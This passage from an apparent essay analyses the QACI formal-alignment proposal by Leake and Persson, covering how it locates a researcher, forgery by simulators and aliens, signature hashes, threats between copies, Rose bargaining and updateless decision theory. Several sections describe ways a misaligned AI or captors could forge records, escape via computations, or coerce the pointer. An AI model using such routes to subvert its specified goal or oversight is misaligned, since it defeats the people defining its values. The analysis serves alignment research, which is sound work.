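The round trip allows some odd pairs. For example, f could read an unrelated stretch of memory and flip a fixed list of bits to produce q, while g reverses the flips. This pair passes, but f has to contain the list, which takes as many bits as the file. For a 268-megabyte file, that is far more bits than f would need to find the real one.

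### Branches as counterfactuals

A program g could meet all these conditions and still build a bizarre replacement, such as a world with the new question in the file and no researcher. SimilarPasts is meant to prevent this by favouring replacements that share a history with the original. It adds up, over every earlier state ω₀ of the universe,

P(ω₀) × F(ω₀, ω) × F(ω₀, ω′).

The more recently ω and ω′ split, the more their common ancestors contribute, because a recent ancestor contributes a lot and a remote one contributes little.

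This works only with the repaired F. Under the published F, if ω and ω′ both occur only at step T, with Born weights p and p′, the sum is p × p′ times a number that depends only on the universe and T, so a branch that split off on Monday morning scores no better than one that split off shortly after the Big Bang.

If a quantum process generates q, every other string of the same length appears in some branch. These branches all have the same Born weight and separate at the moment of generation. To replace q with q′, the formula can select the branch where the generator produced q′. On the many-worlds view, the researcher in that branch is as real as the one in ours, and the two had the same past until Monday.

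If an ordinary program generates the file from a fixed seed, almost no branch contains the replacement. F includes the Born weight of the state it starts from, so a replacement that occurs in no branch has no future and gets no answer. Designers using the formula should therefore take the bits from a quantum source.

### Signed answers

The search for r has an extra difficulty because the designers know only q. The formula has to consider every possible answer and measure how easily it can find each one. It could obtain any 100-bit answer from any 100 bits of memory by flipping the right ones, which would take only 100 bits to specify. Finding the researcher took 400 bits in the invented example, so short answers that nobody wrote would outweigh hers.

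One reader of Leake and Persson's post saw no purpose in its use of signatures, but they address this difficulty. The file r must contain

ExpensiveHash(answer, q′), followed by the answer.

A hash is a calculation that turns data of any length into a random-looking string of fixed length, here 2^31 bits. With the hash, a program that fakes an answer by flipping bits needs a list of two billion flips, unless it can calculate the hash itself.

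Leake and Persson therefore require a hash that people can compute but that the AI can't, even with superintelligent tricks. For example, the hash might need a quantum computer while the AI is confined to ordinary hardware. Computing it should also take longer than running the correct f and g. These requirements seem hard to satisfy together, because the correct f has to find one file in a description of an entire world. If this takes 10^60 steps and the researchers' computer needs 10^20 for the hash, a cheating program could compute the hash and its running time would hardly increase. Leake and Persson would like a more formal way to check that neither these programs nor the AI is computing it.

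The signature also doesn't identify who signed, because it contains no secret. Anyone who knows the question and has enough computing power to calculate the hash can sign any answer. An AI that starts during the researcher's week could fill its surroundings with its own signed answers. Leake again relies on the preference for early matches to guard against this. An answer saved two days after the question gets about four times the time weight of one saved after four days. A signed draft would likewise get more time weight than a later final answer, so the researcher shouldn't sign a draft she plans to change.

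### Between two observations

A random file contains no evidence of a human history, so the observations supply it. They may include an explanation of QACI, the AI's source code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. The second observation is mostly a newer version of the first.

Loc looks for μ₁ anywhere in the universe, then looks for q and μ₂ in its future. The candidate counts only if

F(state with q, state with μ₂) > F(state with μ₂, state with q).

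If each state occurs only once, the right-hand side is zero whenever the question came first. Leake calls this condition a bit hacky, but it should exclude any copy of the question that an AI makes after μ₂.

The published formula doesn't apply the condition to the answer. The dialogue requires the answer to come before the AI, but the formula only looks for it after q′ and relies on closeness in time. One open problem Leake lists is that someone could launch a misaligned superintelligence during the hypothetical week.

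### The four kinds of copy

In a universe of random-looking bits, a chance match for n bits should first appear near step 2^n, where the time weight is

w(2^n) ≈ 0.61 × 2^−2n,

or about 2^−2n. For 1,000 bits this is around 2^−2000, far less than the 2^−1000 that an ordinary 1,000-bit address would give.

But the machine is quantum, and a universe that makes n quantum coin flips contains every n-bit string after roughly n steps, each in a branch with Born weight 2^−n. For a 1,000-bit string, the total weight is about 2^−1020, so the forgers' penalty, measured in bits, is only about half what it would be if they waited. Leake asks whether aliens could use many-worlds to forge any record the designers might choose.

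The rule that keeps only the heaviest matches makes this worse. On a many-worlds view, our world-state's weight is almost certainly exponentially small, though Leake and Persson hope it isn't. A world-state includes the outcome of every quantum event, even those in distant stars that have nothing to do with the file. After 10^20 events whose more likely outcome has probability 0.9, the heaviest world-state has a weight of about 2^−(1.5 × 10^19). A bare universe of 10^12 coin flips that happen to spell out q and both observations has a weight of around 2^−(10^12), which is vastly greater.

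So the formula might select an accidental record in an almost empty universe over the one the researcher made. Any signed answers there would also be accidents, but after rescaling they would count in full. A better rule might total the branches that contain the file at each step, then choose among the steps. Irrelevant events would no longer reduce the total, and early matches could still be chosen.

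Distant duplicates are less of a problem for the formula. The original file and its duplicate can be part of the same world-state, so neither is closer in time. Their relative weight then depends on the simplicity of f, and if their addresses are about equally long, both keep substantial weight. This does little harm, since QACI only uses the humans to answer a question.

Loc gives more weight to the state just after the computer wrote the file, so branches that split after Monday don't compete as locations for the question. They can still contain different answers, as in the earlier detector example, where the cautious answer had a Born weight of 0.9 and the bold one 0.1. A state's Born weight enters Loc twice, through δ and through SimilarPasts. If each answer occurs in a single world-state, this raises the odds for the cautious answer from 9:1 to at least 81:1, so QACI departs from the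 Born weights even where it seems to rely on them.

Simulated copies need a closer look, because some parts of the formula resist them and others help them.

| Part of the formula | Effect on a simulation of the researcher's week |
|---|---|
| Closest match | Excludes it if the same f also finds the original, but not if f reads only the simulation |
| Date in the universe | Almost none: starting 1,000 years later costs about one part in seven million |
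| Delay between records | Favours fast simulations |
| SimilarPasts | Counts against a replay of recorded random bits, but not against simulators who draw new quantum bits |
| Signature | None if the simulators can compute the hash |
| Order of the records | None if they simulate the whole sequence |

The rule gives more weight to records made close together, so a simulation gains weight by running faster than the original events. This is because the delays n₂ are measured in steps of the universe that contains the simulation, not in days inside it. If historians simulate a week in ten minutes, the delay from μ₁ to q is about 1,000 times shorter than in the original, which multiplies the weight by about a million. The shorter delay from μ₁ to μ₂ multiplies it by another million.

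SimilarPasts works against those historians if they copy q from an archive. The branches with other strings split from theirs centuries ago, on the original Monday, so a replacement shares only a remote past with the simulation, whereas the researcher's own replacements split off a moment ago.

None of this excludes simulators in another universe. Loc searches for the closest match within one universe at a time, so it never compares their copy with ours. Their universe may have simpler laws, which the squared weights favor more strongly than the universal prior did. If they generate the random file with quantum coin flips, their copy incurs the same penalty for it as ours.

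### Accidental and deliberate mislocation

Leake calls a mislocation naive if the formula picks out the wrong thing by accident, such as a Boltzmann brain, and adversarial if an agent arranged it. The two need different defences because accidental errors, unlike deliberate ones, tend to cancel out.

Suppose the researcher's answer has 1 percent of the total weight and the other 99 percent is spread equally over a trillion unrelated, random scorings. Together, the random scorings typically raise or lower an action's average score by about three ten-millionths. Her scores can change it by as much as a hundredth, so they easily outweigh the random ones. If one simulator controlled the same 99 percent, its scores would decide nearly everything. Leake's hope that the signal will outweigh the noise is therefore reasonable for accidents, provided that no single accident gets much of the weight.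 The bare universe described above could get that much.

Alien superintelligences or AIs built on Earth, including those QACI itself produces, may deliberately cause mislocations. QACI is meant to ensure that an AI gains nothing by filling nearly all the space it can reach with fake questions and answers. The order condition achieves this if the AI writes only fake questions, since they come after μ₂. But the AI could also write fake observations around each question, in the right order and in enormous, conspicuous letters. Only the preference for the closest match would then work against the AI, and a program f that reads only the conspicuous copies would avoid that preference too.

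Leake and Persson considered having the formula define a utility function over worlds, so that the AI might ignore situations where it can't affect much because it is in what they call "hijacked sims". They weren't sure how this would work or whether it would help. They also considered locating the AI's own action or its running code and linking the question to it, but doubted that this would prevent the failures they worried about most. They are left hoping that people inside QACI will find a decision theory that deals with the attackers, or that bargaining between the resulting scores will limit the damage.

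Another idea is to replace the fixed observations with something like a lookup table for the entire internet, which fetches each entry only when the AI asks for it. The data would never change, but there could be far more than anyone could download, so a forger would have far more to get right. Leake thinks this might help against forgery through many-worlds, but says that connecting the AI to the internet is probably too dangerous.

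### Readers' objections

A common objection is that nobody could carry out such a search. The post *To MIRI-style folk, you can’t simulate the universe from the beginning* argues that no computer inside the universe can replay its whole history, because tiny unknown details soon grow into large differences. A defender of QACI replies that the AI only has to make good guesses, just as most people could guess that a neighbour was more likely to be thinking about his own family at noon yesterday than about theirs. The critic accepts that chaos doesn't break the formalism in this way, but still doubts that anyone could ever simulate the past exactly.

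The reply seems right about the definition. It also means that in practice the AI would act on its best guess about the researcher's answer. A commenter under *The formal goal is a pointer* asks how an AI that doesn't yet understand its goal will avoid a catastrophic mistake. The post's author thinks an AI would probably be less overconfident than people and suggests adapting a rule against doing harm, but has not worked out a version for QACI.

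The commenter also asks what happens if QACI finds the intended person but that person has bad values, or would acquire them when handed control of the future, and gives Mao Zedong as one example. The author is 60 percent confident that nearly everyone would reach much the same values with enough rationality and a good decision theory, and expects the person to be an altruistic alignment researcher. The commenter wouldn't trust even himself to reflect well in that position, and would prefer to point the AI at a social process that most people have reason to trust. The formula could partly accommodate this, since a committee could produce the answer file, but its members would still have only their chain of imagined weeks to deliberate.

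The power to run unlimited calculations during those weeks is risky because a calculation could turn into an optimizer that tries to hack its way out. When a reader asked what prevents this, Leake answered in *carado's shortform* that nothing fundamentally does, and that the user has to be careful or could avoid using the power at all. This risk makes the power much less valuable than it first appears.

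A commenter under Leake's dialogue has a more practical concern: the AI may have to be strongly superintelligent before the scheme does anything useful. The commenter would prefer a system whose abilities people can increase gradually, and only as far as necessary. In the discussion of *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, a defender says that scoring actions instead of worlds helps, because a weaker AI could produce readable advice or a textbook. This is plausible, but even a weak AI would have to guess reasonably well what the researcher would have written.

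QACI was Orthogonal's main project when Leake announced the organization in *Orthogonal* and predicted significant progress within months to years. No public result from 2025 or 2026 seems to have developed the formula further. This is only weak evidence that work has stopped, because in the announcement Leake favours unlisted posts for sharing research, and Leake also asks people not to publish some lines of work at all.

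## What should the AI do when several copies still qualify?

A search like QACI's can end with several copies, each with some weight. If they disagree, the definition needs a rule for combining their wishes.

### The heaviest copy or the average

Suppose the AI must choose between building hospitals and building computers. It finds three copies of the researcher. One is in the lab, one is in a museum's reconstruction of her week, and one is a captive in a simulation whose owners want the computers and control what she sees. Each copy scores both actions (the scores are invented).

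| Copy | Weight | Hospitals | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Museum | 0.2999 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Captive | 0.0001 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The weighted average score is 0.75 for hospitals and about 100 for computers. The captive copy determines this result with only a ten-thousandth of the weight, because nothing limits the size of her scores.

If all scores must lie between 0 and 1, she can give computers at most 1, and their average falls to 0.35, so hospitals win easily. Her scores can't change the gap between the two averages by more than 0.0001, so they matter only if the other copies' scores leave the two options almost tied. Leake and Persson limit QACI's scores to this range and suggest averaging as a simple way to combine them.

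The AI could instead obey only the heaviest copy, which would shut out the captive completely. But the result then depends on what counts as one answer. Suppose the lab copy's weight is split among three branches, with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, whose researchers all favour hospitals but word their answers differently. The museum's answer, at 0.2999, is now the heaviest, and the AI builds computers. Averaging gives the same result however the lab's weight is divided.

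Averaging can also lead the AI to a compromise. If the lab copy gives a hospital with a large computer centre 0.8 and the museum copy gives it 0.9, the option's weighted average is 0.83, which is higher than that of either original option. Under the heaviest-copy rule, the AI would still choose ordinary hospitals.

Averaging rewards exaggeration. Suppose the lab copy only mildly prefers hospitals, scoring them 0.6 against 0.4 for computers. If the museum copy reports her honest scores, 0.4 for hospitals and 0.7 for computers, hospitals win by 0.54 to 0.49. If she reports 0 and 1 instead, computers win by 0.58 to 0.42. The lab copy can exaggerate too, and if everyone does, the average becomes a weighted vote that ignores how strongly anyone feels.

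### Threats between copies

Limiting the scores restricts how much the captive's opinion counts, but not what her captors can do to things the other copies care about. Suppose the captors will torture a billion simulated people unless the AI builds computers. The lab copy works this out during her week and reluctantly changes her scores to 0.1 for hospitals and 0.3 for computers. Computers now win by 0.42 to 0.19. The captors have got their way by changing the scores of the lab copy, who has a weight of 0.7, even though every score is still between 0 and 1.

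Leake and Persson tentatively suggest replacing the average with Rose bargaining, a bargaining solution devised by a forum writer called Diffractor, to reduce the influence of threats between scoring functions. A bargaining solution is a rule for dividing the gains from an agreement. Many start from what each side would get if the talks failed, so they favour whoever can make failure worse for the other side.

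Suppose Bob can take one of three actions, while Alice can only pay him.

| Bob's action | Bob gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| His favourite | 40 | 10 |
| Best in total | 30 | 50 |
| Spiteful | 35 | −100 |

An older rule, the CoCo value, assumes that if talks fail, Bob will do whatever puts him furthest ahead of Alice, which here is the spiteful action. Switching to the outcome with the highest total payoff adds 145, which they split equally, so Bob ends with 107.5 and Alice with −27.5. If the spiteful action reduced Alice's payoff by 1,000 instead of 100, Bob would end with 557.5. The rule therefore gives him an incentive to invent worse things to do to her.

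Under the Rose value, Alice pays Bob just enough to match what he could get by choosing the action that is best for him. She pays him 10 to choose the action with the highest total payoff, and both end with 40. Bob's spiteful action doesn't affect this result, however much it would hurt Alice.

"Rose" stands for random-order surplus extraction, because when both sides can act, the rule averages over who moves first. Let M be the largest total they can reach together. If Alice moves first, she can secure

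S_A = max over a of [max over b of (U_A + U_B) − max over b of U_B],

where a is her action, b is Bob's, and U_A and U_B are what they get. She picks an action, pays Bob what he could get by responding selfishly, and keeps the rest of the best total. Bob's S_B is defined in the same way, and Alice's Rose value is

½M + ½(S_A − S_B).

If Alice acquires a button that reduces Bob's utility by d whatever he does, pressing it lowers both terms inside the square brackets by d. Their difference stays the same, so she gains nothing from having the button.

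This protection is weaker against conditional threats, which harm someone only if they refuse a demand. Suppose Bob has ten coins and can keep them or give them to Alice. The Rose value lets him keep all ten. If Alice can arrange for his house to burn down only if he keeps the coins, the Rose value gives them five each. She gets five coins whether the house is worth ten coins or a million, so making the threat worse doesn't help her.

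The captors' threat of torture is also conditional, so Rose bargaining would limit what they gain but not eliminate it. Ignoring all conditional threats would be hard, since a homeowner who promises to resist a burglar is also making one.

There are two further obstacles to using Rose in a pointer. First, the scoring functions have no money to pay each other with. A version of Rose without money exists, but it can give several solutions to the same problem, and Diffractor had not proved that it always gives at least one. Second, Rose treats the parties as equals, because every order of moving is equally likely. Unless designers find a way to include the weights, the captive copy's share of the vote would no longer be a ten-thousandth, and it would count as one of three equal parties.

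### Weighting worlds by influence

The AI could also weight each world by how much its choice matters there, which was the earlier reason for acting as if there were no simulators. Suppose it thinks it has a 0.9 chance of being in a simulation, where it can affect only a millionth as much as it could outside. The simulated case then gets a weight of 0.9 × 10^−6 and the unsimulated case a weight of 0.1, about 111,000 times as much.

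These two numbers aren't independent, however. Tomasik points out that a civilization with a larger future offers its early members more influence, but can also run more simulations of them, which lowers the chance of being an early member. He compares the value of trying to improve the far future with the value of helping now, and gets a ratio of

T × D / (E/N + F).

N is the amount of experience future computers will produce, and E is the amount on Earth in the near term. F is the share of N spent simulating planets at our stage. T measures how much more intense and controllable future experiences are, and D is a discount for how much harder they are to affect reliably from here. As N grows, E/N shrinks towards zero and the ratio levels off at T × D / F, so an enormous future doesn't make the unsimulated case infinitely more important.

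Tomasik's rough guesses are T = 10^4, D = 10^−3 and F = 10^−6, which give a ratio of ten million. He notes that other inputs could bring it below 1. But his D is for one altruist whose work later generations may undo. An AI about to settle the future should have much more reliable influence, which strengthens the case for acting as if it were unsimulated.

The calculation assumes that what happens in a simulation has little effect outside it. Tomasik gives little weight to the objection that we might affect the far future by teaching our simulators something. Simulators who wanted knowledge would do better to use AIs than simulated primates, and one simulation among many adds little, like one reply to a survey of 5,000 people. We also don't know what would help the simulators, or whether we would want to help them.

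These replies work if the simulators are scientists, but not if they run the AI to influence it. Suppose they control a much larger universe and will create a million times as much of what the AI values as our universe could hold, provided it does what they want. The simulated case then counts for 0.9 × 10^6, which is nine million times as much as the unsimulated one. Even if the AI thinks there is only one chance in 100,000 that they will follow through, the simulated case counts 90 times as much, so the rule that was supposed to make the AI ignore simulators makes it obey them. A threat of punishment on the same scale would have the same effect.

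This resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify any sacrifice. Tomasik discusses the reply that a universe with enough resources to help N people also has room for a number of people, roughly proportional to N, who hear false promises of this kind. The chance that a given promise is real would then fall about as fast as the reward grows, and the expected reward would stay finite. But it could still exceed the 0.1 on the other side. The AI would also have to consider simulators who reward the opposite action, and it has no reason to expect the two groups to cancel exactly.

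In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi doubts that the 0.9 has a definite meaning. He suggests testing a probability by asking what someone would bet if the prize were a happy planet appearing far away. But if the bet is about whether we are in a simulation, what they would bet depends on whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation. Matolcsi prefers to ask which action is at stake, and says he mostly acts as if he were not in a simulation.

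To use influence in a pointer, designers would have to define it mathematically. If influence means how much an action changes what the AI values, defining it requires the values that the pointer is supposed to find. If it means something neutral, such as how many bits of the future depend on the action, simulators could inflate it by storing the AI's output on a trillion drives.

### One policy for every instance

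The AI could also stop asking which of its instances it is. In his 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs the AI's code S somewhere inside it. Other programs may run S too. When S receives an input, it considers how all these programs would unfold for each output it could return, and chooses the output whose overall result it prefers.

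The designers give the AI a list of programs P₁, P₂, … and a utility function U(E₁, E₂, …), where E₁ is everything that happens when P₁ runs, and so on. The AI chooses the Y that maximizes

Σ Pr(E₁, E₂, … | Y) × U(E₁, E₂, …).

The probabilities here express the AI's uncertainty about mathematics, since it can't work out exactly what each program does. If the AI cares about each world separately, U can be a weighted sum, with one weight per world. But U could also express a wish such as "at least one world should keep a copy of this library", which can't be written as a weighted sum.

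This idea became known as updateless decision theory, because the AI doesn't discard worlds that its observations seem to rule out. Dai illustrates it with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the AI for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. An AI that sees heads and considers only that world will refuse. An updateless AI compares the expected values, before the toss, of a policy of paying and a policy of refusing, and paying is better by 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

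Simulators who reward the AI for its behaviour are in a similar position to Omega. An updateless AI might do what they want even if it were certain it was outside any simulation, because its policy also determines what happens to its simulated instances. It could adopt a policy of ignoring threats, but there is no agreed definition of a threat. For example, two drivers heading straight for each other will crash if each regards the other's refusal to swerve as a threat and ignores it.

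Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory is a related method. Armstrong argues that a few principles settle what identical agents should do once a decision problem is fully specified, and the theory extends this to non-identical agents. He defends the theory on the practical ground that following it brings certain gains, and doesn't claim it is the ideal decision theory.

The earlier coin, which gives one researcher on heads and two on tails, shows how copies can decide together without first working out who they are. Suppose each copy can buy a ticket for a price x that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. If the copies care about their total winnings, they break even when

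½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 0,

so they should pay up to 2/3. If they care about their average winnings, the factor of 2 disappears and they should pay only 1/2. These prices match the thirder and halfer answers to Sleeping Beauty, but the difference comes from what the copies want and not from what they believe.

In Matolcsi's version, the prize is a piece of chocolate that Beauty will forget eating. If two identical forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much as one, she should bet as if the probability of heads were 1/3. If they are worth no more than one, she should bet as if it were 0.382.

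Tomasik's calculation shows that thinking in this way needn't change the decision. He does it once for a person who might be any one of his copies and again, inspired by Armstrong, for a person who is all of them, and gets the same ratio both times. The two approaches can lead to different decisions when somebody rewards the AI for its policy, or when the value of one copy's life depends on what happens to the others.

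### Who supplies the weights?

The updateless AI needs to know how much weight to give each world. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers four meanings for this weight: the chance that the world is the only real one, the chance that we are in it, how real it is, or how much we care about it. He can't find a weighting that represents complete ignorance under any of the first three. The universal prior, for example, depends on which universal computer is chosen. Dai leans towards the fourth because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, though he admits that this may just turn a hard problem into one about values.

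A commenter objects that if the weights only reflect how much he cares about each world, he might as well care only about worlds where everything goes his way. The reply is that he presumably also cares about other worlds and wants to make them better, just as he wouldn't change his utility function to rate every outcome as infinitely good. On this view, choosing the weights is a job for moral philosophy. This answers the objection for someone who already has fairly stable concerns, but it doesn't tell designers which weights to specify.

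The AI's choice can depend on how much its designers care about each universe. Suppose the AI can either save one person nearby or do something that leads simulators to save 1,000 people in their own universe. If the designers care a hundredth as much about the simulators' universe as about their own, the second option is worth as much as saving ten people nearby, but if they care only a hundred-thousandth as much, it is worth a hundredth of saving one.

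Using the universal prior for these weights would bring back the advantage it may give simulators. Dai suggests that a general decision theory should cover every mathematical structure by default, because we can't rule out that they all exist. But if they don't all exist, the AI could spend resources on deals with nonexistent partners.

The approach also doesn't remove the need to identify the right humans. Dai describes faithfully translating human preferences into preferences about programs as a major open problem. If the AI has to learn those preferences from particular people, the designers still need a pointer to those people.

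### Letting the humans choose

Designers who can't choose the weights might leave the choice to the people the pointer refers to. Those people would have more time to think and could use philosophy that the designers hadn't worked out.

QACI already allows some of this. In Leake and Persson's formula, the inputs to the expression that the researcher writes include the universe in which the search found her and her location there, so her answer can depend on them. For example, she could give every action the same score if the search found her in a simulation. Equal scores don't affect which action has the highest average, so this copy would in effect abstain. She would need a mathematical test for being in a simulation. Nobody has one now, but she could use her chain of imagined weeks to look for one.

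However, captive copies, meaning those that simulators control, won't abstain. Suppose the designers' initial rule gives 0.3 of the weight to the intended humans, 0.3 to honest simulated copies and 0.4 to captives. Each group then proposes how to redistribute the weight, and the AI averages the proposals. The intended humans and the honest copies both give all the weight to the intended humans, while the captives give it all to themselves.

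| | Intended humans | Honest copies | Captives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rule | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| After one round | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| After two rounds | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The first round of voting helps a lot. An AI that obeyed the heaviest group would have followed the captives before the vote but would follow the intended humans after it. Further rounds change nothing, though, and the captives keep exactly the share the initial rule gave them, even if that share is 0.99.

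The example also assumes that the honest copies give up their claim, which they might readily do if the AI only needs an answer to a question. But if the weights also determine whose lives the AI improves, each group may prefer itself, as Lewis's snob would, and then even the first round changes nothing.

Letting the humans decide how to weight the copies is circular, because the AI needs some weighting to identify those humans before they can recommend a better one. Similarly, a constitutional convention can write the rules for every later election, but somebody has to decide who attends the convention. The initial weighting can differ from the one the humans would finally choose, but it must give enough weight to people who would correct it and little enough to anyone who would exploit it.
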